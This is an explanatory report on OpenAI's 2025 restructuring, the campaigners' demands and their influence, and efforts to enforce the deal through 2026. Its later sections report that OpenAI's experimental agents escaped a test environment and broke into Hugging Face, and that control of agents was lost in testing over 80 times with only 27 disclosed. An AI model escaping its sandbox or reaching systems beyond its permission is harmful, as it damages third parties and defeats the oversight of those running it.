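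Only the nonprofit can appoint the PBC's directors, but shareholders can also remove them with two-thirds of the votes, up to a limit of one-third of the board in any 12 months. If the nonprofit voted its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining votes would have to be in favour. Shareholders would rarely manage that, and the nonprofit would choose the replacement anyway. The more serious weakness is that, when the deal closed, every director of the nonprofit except Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair, also sat on the PBC's board, so they would mostly have been overseeing their own decisions. The agreement therefore requires that, within a year, a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board. It also requires annual training on the directors' two sets of duties, which the PBC's own compliance officer helps provide.

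The nonprofit must consent before the PBC changes its mission, sells itself or issues new shares that let holders vote on directors. It must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or a reduction in its own rights, and his office can hire experts to review the proposal at the nonprofit's expense. Senior PBC staff must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's board must be available twice a year. The PBC must also report publicly on its mission every year, whereas Delaware law requires only a report to shareholders every two years. Before, the states would have had to prove that directors had breached a general duty, but now they can also sue if OpenAI breaks one of these specific promises.

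### Which conditions had campaigners asked for?

Most of the important terms resemble something that campaigners had requested in public, usually in a stronger form.

| Term of the deal | Closest earlier demand | How far the deal met it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the mission counts on safety and security | Not For Private Gain, May 2025: put the mission first on everything, in the PBC's certificate | Partly |
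| The nonprofit keeps control | Not For Private Gain, April 2025: keep the existing control | In a weaker form |
| The nonprofit can remove directors | Not For Private Gain, May 2025: let it remove directors and executives | For directors only |
| The PBC adopts the Charter | Encode, December 2024, and former employees, April 2025: preserve the promise to assist a safer project | Yes, but not in the certificate |
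| Most PBC directors are independent | Not For Private Gain, April 2025: a majority with no direct or indirect interest in the business | Partly, because the PBC's board judges who is independent |
| The nonprofit can use the PBC's staff, research and models | Not For Private Gain, April 2025: give the board its own staff and budget | Partly |
| Two directors serve only on the nonprofit's board | EyesOnOpenAI, April 2025: move the assets to fully independent charities | Very little |
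| Bonta can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense | Public Citizen, September 2024: an expert panel on AGI, paid for by OpenAI | Partly |
| The nonprofit gets 26% | EyesOnOpenAI, April 2025: value its assets at $97.4 billion or more | The sum is higher, but the assets stayed with the nonprofit |
| OpenAI's headquarters stay in California | No known campaign demand | |
| OpenAI keeps working to reduce risks to teenagers | No demand in the main letters about the restructuring | |

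A resemblance between the campaigners' requests and the final deal doesn't prove that the campaigns influenced it. The campaigners made dozens of requests, many for things that any lawyer supervising a charity would consider. In a few cases, OpenAI had agreed before the request could have had much effect. For example, its lawyers told Bonta on 15 May 2025 that the nonprofit would be able to remove directors, within days of Not For Private Gain's letter asking for that power.

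### Why did OpenAI change its plan in May 2025?

When OpenAI announced on 5 May that the nonprofit would keep control, it credited conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice said more narrowly that OpenAI changed the plan after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, also acknowledged in October that talks with the two states had changed the plan, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025). All three accounts therefore give the attorneys general some credit. OpenAI's phrase "civic leaders" could include the California charities, but also the advisers it had just appointed to its nonprofit commission.

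Both attorneys general began their reviews before the April letters. Jennings opened hers in October 2024. Bonta said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had been investigating for "the last year and a half". That would put the start in spring 2024, counting back from October 2025, before newspapers reported the plan. He may have been rounding, or his staff may have begun with wider complaints about OpenAI, which Public Citizen had been sending since January 2024. The early reviews explain why both offices were ready to bargain by May. Because the reviews were already under way, Not For Private Gain's first letter, which reached the attorneys general 18 days before the reversal, can't have started the process, but it could have strengthened the offices' position near the end.

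Jennings also hired the law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman and the investment bank Moelis, so she was unlikely to depend on volunteers for corporate law. Her office was less familiar with AI. Her spokesman told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the state rarely intervenes in a charity's structure, and that when it does, the charity usually runs hospitals. This supports Whitmer's view that campaigners helped officials most by explaining why ordinary questions about boards and shares mattered so much at a company trying to build AGI. He also thought public support had encouraged the offices to confront a rich opponent. Whitmer runs an organisation that benefits from being seen as effective, but he acknowledged that nobody would ever really know how much the pressure had achieved.

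Musk's lawsuit gave OpenAI another reason to keep the nonprofit in control, since giving up control before the trial would have been risky for the directors. The lawsuit doesn't explain the details of the new plan, and the plan didn't persuade Musk to drop the case. His $97.4 billion bid made it harder to give the nonprofit a small stake, but the high price had no bearing on who should control safety.

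The bid may have affected control in another way, because it gave OpenAI a reason to consider special voting rights for the nonprofit. The Financial Times reported these in February as a possible defence against a takeover. If the nonprofit alone appoints the directors, a buyer can acquire most of the shares without controlling the board. Page Hedley, another of Not For Private Gain's organisers, suspected that OpenAI had repackaged this defence as a concession. When Frazier and colleagues asked him in May whether the campaign had succeeded, he said it had not.

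Hedley's explanation fits the power to appoint directors well. The Financial Times report came two months before the open letter, and directors who sit on both boards lose little by giving the nonprofit that power. But OpenAI wouldn't have to notify two states of changes in its governance, or let a safety committee stop its products, to protect itself from a takeover.

Investors' deadlines, such as SoftBank's, explain why OpenAI wanted to settle quickly, but they don't explain the terms the two sides agreed on. The deadlines also put pressure on the officials, because blocking the deal might have damaged one of California's most valuable companies.

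### What shaped the final terms?

Between May and October, OpenAI's position changed most on how much priority to give its mission. Its lawyers told Bonta in May that the PBC's directors would have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. By October, the directors could consider only the mission on safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain had asked for a rule of this kind five months earlier. Protection against a takeover doesn't explain the change, and investors had no obvious reason to want it.

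The officials might have reached the same answer on their own. Jennings said in her announcement that she had focused from the start of her review on keeping the mission ahead of the PBC's financial interests. Her office wrote this after the fact, but it is plausible because the mission's priority is the central issue in charity law. The limit to safety and security may also reflect events unrelated to the restructuring campaigns. In September 2025, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides, Bonta and Jennings wrote to OpenAI's board that the deaths were "unacceptable" and that its charitable mission required it to ensure safety. Obsolete argued that OpenAI's later changes to ChatGPT had helped persuade Bonta and Jennings not to challenge the restructuring. The condition about teenagers almost certainly comes from the same safety concern.

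Whitmer saw a small clue in one of the two agreements, which used the word "primacy". He said the word was unusual and had appeared in his group's own submissions. Jennings's announcement uses it too. But Not For Private Gain's May letter quotes OpenAI's own website on the "primacy of the mission above all", so the officials could easily have taken the word from OpenAI.

The evidence about the Charter is better. A lawyer in Jennings's office told the Financial Times that it was "important to us" and "one of the key concessions that we got", as quoted in Not For Private Gain's November statement. Encode, the former employees and the open letter's signers had all argued that the Charter's promise to assist a safer project was worth saving. None of the commercial explanations explains why OpenAI agreed to keep a promise that might require it to help a competitor. But the lawyer didn't say where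 the office got the idea, and the office could have read the Charter on OpenAI's website.

Microsoft could also have blocked the restructuring, and it negotiated separately. It received a stake worth about $135 billion, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. In return, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's computing and any claim to OpenAI's consumer hardware, according to Fortune (2025). It kept rights to OpenAI's technology, including any AGI, until 2032. These negotiations explain much of why the nonprofit lost its claim to AGI, which would have been hard to combine with Microsoft's new rights. They may also have limited the nonprofit's stake, since every share for Microsoft left less for everyone else, but they don't explain the conditions on safety.

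At least some of the terms came from the officials' own priorities, such as Bonta's aim of keeping OpenAI's headquarters in California. His announcement of the deal lists the company's commitment to stay in the state alongside safety and the proper use of charitable assets. OpenAI executives had told the Wall Street Journal that the company might leave if it didn't get its way, according to Obsolete, although Altman said he had assured Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if sued.

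### What the campaigners did not get

The campaigners failed to obtain four of their main demands.

Not For Private Gain called for the mission to come first in every decision. It raised the concern that the new rule doesn't clearly cover lobbying, where OpenAI might gain commercially from opposing laws that would protect the public.

The signers of the open letter also wanted to keep the profit caps. The nonprofit's warrant replaces a small part of what it lost. If OpenAI were worth $5 trillion, the warrant could bring the nonprofit shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars, according to a report by The Information that Obsolete cites. But the caps were designed for even more extreme outcomes. Obsolete used the economist Anton Korinek's assumptions to describe one such case, in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion. Under the caps, the nonprofit would have received the overwhelming majority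 of that value, whereas its 26% stake would be worth about $8 trillion before counting the warrant.

The warrant also creates a conflict of interest. It pays out only if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, or nearly 17% a year on average. Not For Private Gain worried that this would give the nonprofit a financial reason to favour speed when its safety committee should be cautious.

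The nonprofit also lost its right to govern AGI, which the PBC and Microsoft can now sell. The nonprofit can still object on safety grounds, but it has no special right to decide who benefits from a safe AGI. Whitmer called this a "poignant loss". Not For Private Gain acknowledged that nonprofit ownership would have been a very large concession from a company that hoped to go public.

EyesOnOpenAI did not get the independent public trust that the San Francisco Foundation had called for. The nonprofit that had proposed the restructuring kept the assets and now holds most of its wealth in the company's shares.

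### How critics and OpenAI judged the deal

Not For Private Gain gave the deal qualified approval in November 2025, calling it a "substantial improvement" on the original plan but adding that it "plainly does not advance" OpenAI's mission. Whitmer reconciled the two judgements by saying that the deal was certainly better than the December plan, and arguably better than how OpenAI had operated in practice, because officials were now watching. But Whitmer also called it "just a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been". In September 2026 Not For Private Gain described the restructuring as "a major loss for the public", though it still valued the nonprofit's authority over safety.

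In its September 2025 letter, Public Citizen had asked both states to reject the plan, and it opposed the final version too. Its president, Robert Weissman, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Kolter later testified that the safety committee had delayed models, so the nonprofit had done more than Weissman could have known. Weissman also objected to the overlapping boards. Kolter's testimony doesn't affect that objection, which Not For Private Gain largely shared.

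EyesOnOpenAI judged the deal by whether the charity would be independent of the company. The deal failed that test, and in 2026 the coalition asked Bonta to reopen it.

Other critics disagreed about whether to emphasise safety or money. Todor Markov, the former employee who had called the Charter a smoke screen, found the outcome better than he had expected, partly because the nonprofit's directors still had a duty the states could enforce. The Midas Project looked at what the public had given up and called OpenAI possibly "one of the worst financially performing nonprofits in history". Both views are reasonable, because the deal protected the nonprofit's say over dangerous models much better than its claim on very large profits.

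OpenAI described the result as continuity. Taylor wrote that the nonprofit "remains in control" and would have major resources before AGI arrived, while Altman thanked the two attorneys general, Microsoft and OpenAI's investors. The company said little about the conditions in its announcement, perhaps because investors would have preferred fewer of them. At the 2026 trial, however, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy cited the state oversight in the company's favor, telling the jury that the foundation had roughly $200 billion in assets and answered to "not 1 but 2 state attorneys general", according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

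Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, approved of the new form. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a PBC was "a clear and durable vehicle" for companies with aims beyond profit. Obsolete criticised the officials, arguing that the law allowed the restructuring only if it advanced the mission, and that they had the power to block it and chose not to.

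### How much influence did the campaigners have on each condition?

Campaigners probably had the most influence on the mission's priority in safety and security decisions. They asked for it in detail, OpenAI's position changed afterwards, and the commercial explanations don't account for the change. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the offices could have thought of it themselves. Campaigners also probably helped to save the Charter. They had defended it for ten months, and a Delaware official named it as a key concession. But that victory is smaller, because the Charter isn't in the PBC's certificate and may be difficult to enforce.

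The campaigns had at most a moderate influence on the May decision to keep the nonprofit in control. The two offices were the direct cause, and Musk's lawsuit and the fear of a takeover were further reasons for it. Public opposition made it easier for officials to insist on nonprofit control and more embarrassing for OpenAI to refuse, but nobody has shown that the December plan would have survived without that opposition. Takeover protection explains the specific power to appoint and remove directors at least as well as the campaigns do.

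The campaigns' effect on the size of the nonprofit's stake is the hardest to judge. Public Citizen and EyesOnOpenAI kept asking what the charity's assets were worth, Musk put a dollar value on them, Moelis analysed the deal for Delaware, and Microsoft bargained for its own share. Any of these could have affected the size of the stake, and the negotiating records that might show how much each mattered are private.

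Campaigners had less effect on the safety committee's powers, which already existed, and on the majority of independent directors, which OpenAI had already promised. The two offices had their own reasons to want the access that regular meetings and advance notice gave them. The requirement for a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board is a small step towards the independence that EyesOnOpenAI and Public Citizen had demanded, so they may deserve some credit for it. There is no visible sign that the campaigns against the restructuring influenced the conditions on teenagers or on OpenAI's headquarters.

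## What have campaigners done to enforce the agreement since October 2025?

Once the restructuring closed, OpenAI's critics could no longer stop it, so they began checking whether the company kept its promises to California and Delaware. They graded its compliance, asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to reopen the agreement, and complained to other regulators. OpenAI has met some of their demands, most visibly by adding a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a cyberattack that July, but under laws that apply to any business. In the attack, OpenAI's experimental AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

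### From blocking a deal to policing promises

In 2025 the campaigners had to persuade two officials that the proposed restructuring was wrong. To enforce the agreement, they have to show that OpenAI broke a specific promise, and usually only OpenAI has the evidence. In a November 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain's organisers wrote that how OpenAI carried out the deal might matter more than its legal terms.

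Only the two attorneys general can enforce the promises, because OpenAI made them to the states, not the public. They can sue if OpenAI breaks a term, and they can also act if the nonprofit's directors neglect their duties, for example by letting the company release a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said soon after the deal that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". Not For Private Gain urged both offices not to rely on OpenAI's assurances, and to make the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee record its reasons for every important decision. Without such records, an official investigating a bad release would have only the directors' later account of their reasoning.

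The Midas Project tried a different law, California's AI safety act (SB 53). The act allows penalties of up to $1 million when a developer breaks its own published safety framework, though only the attorney general can sue for them. In February 2026 the group accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't. In September the group complained that OpenAI had released its Astra models without the risk assessments it had promised, including one on losing control of a model (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

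OpenAI can limit its exposure to this law by promising less. In May 2026 it published a second, narrower framework to comply with SB 53. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the older framework covers models OpenAI uses internally, while the new one mostly covers models it releases. This difference is relevant to the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents that carried it out were running on unreleased models.

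### What happened to the five indicators

Not For Private Gain's November statement listed five ways to judge whether OpenAI was taking its new structure seriously: how directors handled their loyalties to two boards, a new independent director, an independent chief executive for the nonprofit, resources for the safety committee, and transparency. In early September 2026, the organisers reviewed OpenAI's progress.

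Campaigners found little progress on the overlapping boards. In July OpenAI had added David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY to both boards. Both of their companies are OpenAI customers. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the nonprofit's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. OpenAI hasn't said whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers, or what directors do when their two duties conflict. Critics quoted by The Chronicle of Philanthropy contrast this arrangement with that of the Novo Nordisk Foundation, whose board is fully independent.

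At the trial in May, Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the public benefit corporation (PBC) as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The question was about research staff, so he may only have meant that the nonprofit doesn't run experiments. But he didn't mention that the agreement gives the nonprofit the power to stop unsafe releases.

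OpenAI did better on the new director. On 9 September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board but not the PBC's. This was about six weeks before the deadline, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a review that critics published in October. Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led a team at OpenAI, has the kind of expertise that Not For Private Gain had asked for. But nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on the PBC's board, so he and Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, can't outvote them.

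The Foundation still had no chief executive in early September 2026, ten months after the restructuring. Not For Private Gain wanted someone qualified to oversee OpenAI's safety decisions and independent of the company, which ruled out Altman. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026. They included Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, to run its programme on AI resilience, and Jacob Trefethen, an experienced funder of health research. These are serious appointments, but their job is to make grants, not to oversee the company's safety decisions.

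Resources for the safety committee are harder to judge. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had any staff of its own. The PBC has to supply the nonprofit with people and resources under a contract that OpenAI hasn't published, so the committee may be getting help that outsiders can't see. The committee's directors are part-time and can only act on problems that someone reports to them. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation into the Hugging Face attack, but it hasn't said whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs beforehand.

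The main test of transparency is the PBC's annual public report on its mission, first due around the end of October 2026. It had not appeared by early September, when Not For Private Gain listed eight topics it should cover, including which decisions count as "safety and security", when the committee had used its powers, and how OpenAI would carry out its promise to assist a safer project. The organisers also wanted OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's powers would survive a stock-market flotation (IPO), which the company's finance chief expected in 2027 or sooner. The report could describe the board's choices in general terms and leave most of these questions unanswered.

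The Foundation's first tax filing since the restructuring shows that it held about $140.2 billion in shares and rights to another $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times account quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Those rights are probably the warrant for more shares that the Foundation received in the deal. If so, outsiders now have an estimate of the warrant's value, which is part of what Not For Private Gain had asked for, but not its full terms.

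The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or roughly 0.02% of its year-end assets. That comparison is a little unfair, because it had only $14 million at the start of the year and received its new stake two months before the end. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. A private foundation of the same size would have to spend about 5% of its assets, or more than $8 billion, but the Foundation isn't legally a private foundation, and nearly all its wealth is in a company that isn't yet publicly traded.

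### Twenty terms, five confirmed

Not For Private Gain's September review also gave a verdict on each of 20 terms in the agreement.

| Verdict in September 2026 | Number of terms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The nonprofit's power over directors, the published Charter |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Meetings with the attorneys general, training for directors on both boards |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
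| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission on safety, resources for the nonprofit, a majority of independent directors |
| Uncertain | 1 | Board committees made up of independent directors |
| To be determined | 2 | A second director for the nonprofit alone, the annual report |

The organisers mostly used "presumed compliant" when they had seen no sign of a breach but couldn't check. They could confirm only a quarter of the terms, and they found no definite breach.

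The campaigners' most serious doubt was whether directors had followed the rule that they consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security. They based this doubt largely on the Hugging Face attack. In early July agents had crashed one of OpenAI's internal servers, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. Resuming them so soon looks careless, but the rule binds directors, and employees made the decisions that have become public. To prove a breach, an attorney general would need evidence that directors had put money ahead of safety. It might be easier to show that the nonprofit's directors had failed to supervise the company, which would break their general duty to the charity.

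### EyesOnOpenAI's letters

EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition of California charities and unions, had never accepted the deal. On 6 May 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit, it wrote to Bonta asking him to revisit the deal. In the coalition's announcement, published by the Economic Security Project, Orson Aguilar said there was growing evidence that OpenAI had withheld important facts while seeking Bonta's agreement.

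The coalition argued that trial evidence showed OpenAI's leaders had judged its structure by what they personally stood to gain. It also cited text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott, which it thought raised the question of whether Microsoft had hand-picked OpenAI's board. It asked Bonta for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before any IPO, and for a review of whether the board could act independently.

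Bonta can't rewrite the agreement by himself, since neither side can end it alone. He would need OpenAI's consent or a court order to get the nonprofit a larger stake. Proof that OpenAI had misled his office would greatly strengthen his position, but the coalition's announcement doesn't identify a specific fact that OpenAI hid.

Later that month the coalition sent Bonta a more specific complaint, about OpenAI's agreement to buy computing equipment from the chip company Cerebras Systems. The *OpenAI Report Card* puts the contract at $20 billion and dates it to about two months after the October agreement. Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that the coalition told Bonta that Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and the director Adam D'Angelo all owned shares in Cerebras. The coalition called this "evidence of self-dealing" and asked him to investigate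 the contract, find out whether OpenAI had kept details from his office, and make the company produce documents.

The complaint relies on section 5233 of California's Corporations Code, which restricts a charity's dealings with its own directors but doesn't ban them. As is usual for such deals, the terms must be fair and directors with no stake must have given informed approval. The board must also have reasonably concluded that it couldn't get better terms. So the size of the contract matters less than who approved it and what they knew.

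Two of the four people named add little to the coalition's case, because Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024, long before it signed the contract, and Brockman isn't a director of the nonprofit. OpenAI could also argue that section 5233 covers contracts made by a charity, not purchases by the PBC it controls. But Altman's and D'Angelo's shareholdings are a conflict of interest, and Bonta could reasonably ask whether the two men took part in the decision.

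Cerebras disclosed the shareholdings in its application to go public. More information about Altman's investments came out at the trial. The *OpenAI Report Card* says he had more than $2 billion in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI, including roughly $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion. These investments don't show that OpenAI overpaid the companies.

Russell's article includes no reply from OpenAI or Bonta. Bonta's office eventually told the coalition, in answer to a public records request, that it was investigating OpenAI (Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*). Their article appeared on 22 July, one day after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the investigation was probably not about the attack. Bonta has not publicly agreed to a new valuation or to reopening the deal.

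Aguilar and Bracy also described a letter from the coalition asking the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, to pause OpenAI's IPO or attach conditions until the company had fully disclosed the risks of its structure. The letter gave investors a reason to care about charity law, because a court might later order OpenAI to give the nonprofit more shares. Aguilar and Bracy also wrote that no independent appraiser had confirmed that the nonprofit received fair value. They may be right, but the findings of Moelis, which advised Delaware on the deal, aren't public. Ten state attorneys general have separately asked the SEC to look into Altman's business dealings, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

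### The OpenAI Report Card

The *OpenAI Report Card* came out a year after the October 2025 agreement. EyesOnOpenAI almost certainly issued it, because the text describes a May 2026 letter to Bonta as the issuer's own and quotes a criticism of the board that also appears in the coalition's announcement. It assesses OpenAI, subject by subject, against the requirements of the law and the agreement. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent", and that the company removed safety from its mission and has since dismantled safety teams.

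The verdict on control is fair, because OpenAI appointed the director it had promised and the two boards are still nearly identical. The explanation is less careful. It describes Christiano's appointment as coming "at the last minute", although the deadline was six weeks away, and suggests it was a public relations move. OpenAI was under pressure over the Hugging Face attack at the time, but that doesn't make Christiano a worse director.

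The safety verdict has bigger problems:

- The claim that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring depends on a careers blog. The detailed text under the same heading spreads the closures over about two years and includes Sutskever and Leike's team, which OpenAI disbanded in 2024.
- The removal of "safety" concerns the wording of a mission statement. The legal purpose that binds the nonprofit has been the same since 2020, and Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI compliant on keeping its mission unchanged.
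- According to the report card, the Foundation has to staff the safety committee properly. In the agreement, it is the PBC that has to provide the nonprofit with staff and resources.
- To show that watchdogs doubt the committee has enough resources, the report card cites Not For Private Gain's November 2025 statement, written only weeks after the deal. The September 2026 review would have been much better evidence.

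These mistakes matter because the coalition wants Bonta to act on its evidence, and OpenAI's lawyers would find them quickly. They don't affect the report card's best-supported findings, which are about the overlapping boards and the directors' financial interests.

### California's lawsuit of November 2026

The California Attorney General's Office opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November, Bonta sued the Foundation and the PBC in San Francisco, alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 such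 incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The lawsuit claims that the defendants violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and created a public nuisance, meaning they interfered with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta wants the court to order changes to how OpenAI works, make the defendants surrender any profits from the alleged violations, and fine each defendant $2,500 for every violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the fines would total $400,000. They could be far higher if it counted every customer OpenAI misled. For a company of OpenAI's size, the orders probably matter more than the fines.

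OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published detailed reports on the attack, strengthened its safeguards and would keep working with Bonta's office. Models from Anthropic and Meta had indeed broken into other organisations' systems too, though Not For Private Gain thought OpenAI's case was arguably the most serious.

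The lawsuit doesn't appear to be an attempt to enforce the October 2025 agreement. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only two laws, on unfair competition and nuisance, and the opening pages mention neither the agreement nor charity law. Those pages treat the Foundation and the PBC as a single defendant, "OpenAI", although the agreement relies on the Foundation to restrain the PBC. Any penalty against the Foundation would come out of charitable assets.

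Bonta probably made this choice for practical reasons. His lawyers can compare OpenAI's public statements with what it did to show that it misled people, but they would need to know what directors considered in private to show a breach of the agreement. He could still bring a separate case over the agreement, and evidence from this one might help him.

One allegation also raises doubts about how well the agreement works. Bonta says OpenAI "thwarted" his investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages (also quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If the allegation is true, the quarterly meetings the agreement provides for didn't give him the information he needed about the company's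 most serious safety failure.

There is no public evidence that campaigners prompted the lawsuit. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state began investigating after the attack, which was national news that Bonta would have heard about without a campaign. *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026) reports that on the day of the subpoena he said his office was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer law, also demanded documents from both companies.

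Not For Private Gain had argued in September that the attack was foreseeable, and the complaint calls it "entirely foreseeable". Lawyers use that word in almost every negligence case, so the shared wording is very weak evidence that the complaint drew on the earlier argument. The complaint does quote a public warning by current and former OpenAI employees about losing control of AI, which shows that Bonta's lawyers were using insiders' statements. But that warning was about the speed of AI development, not OpenAI's duties as a charity.
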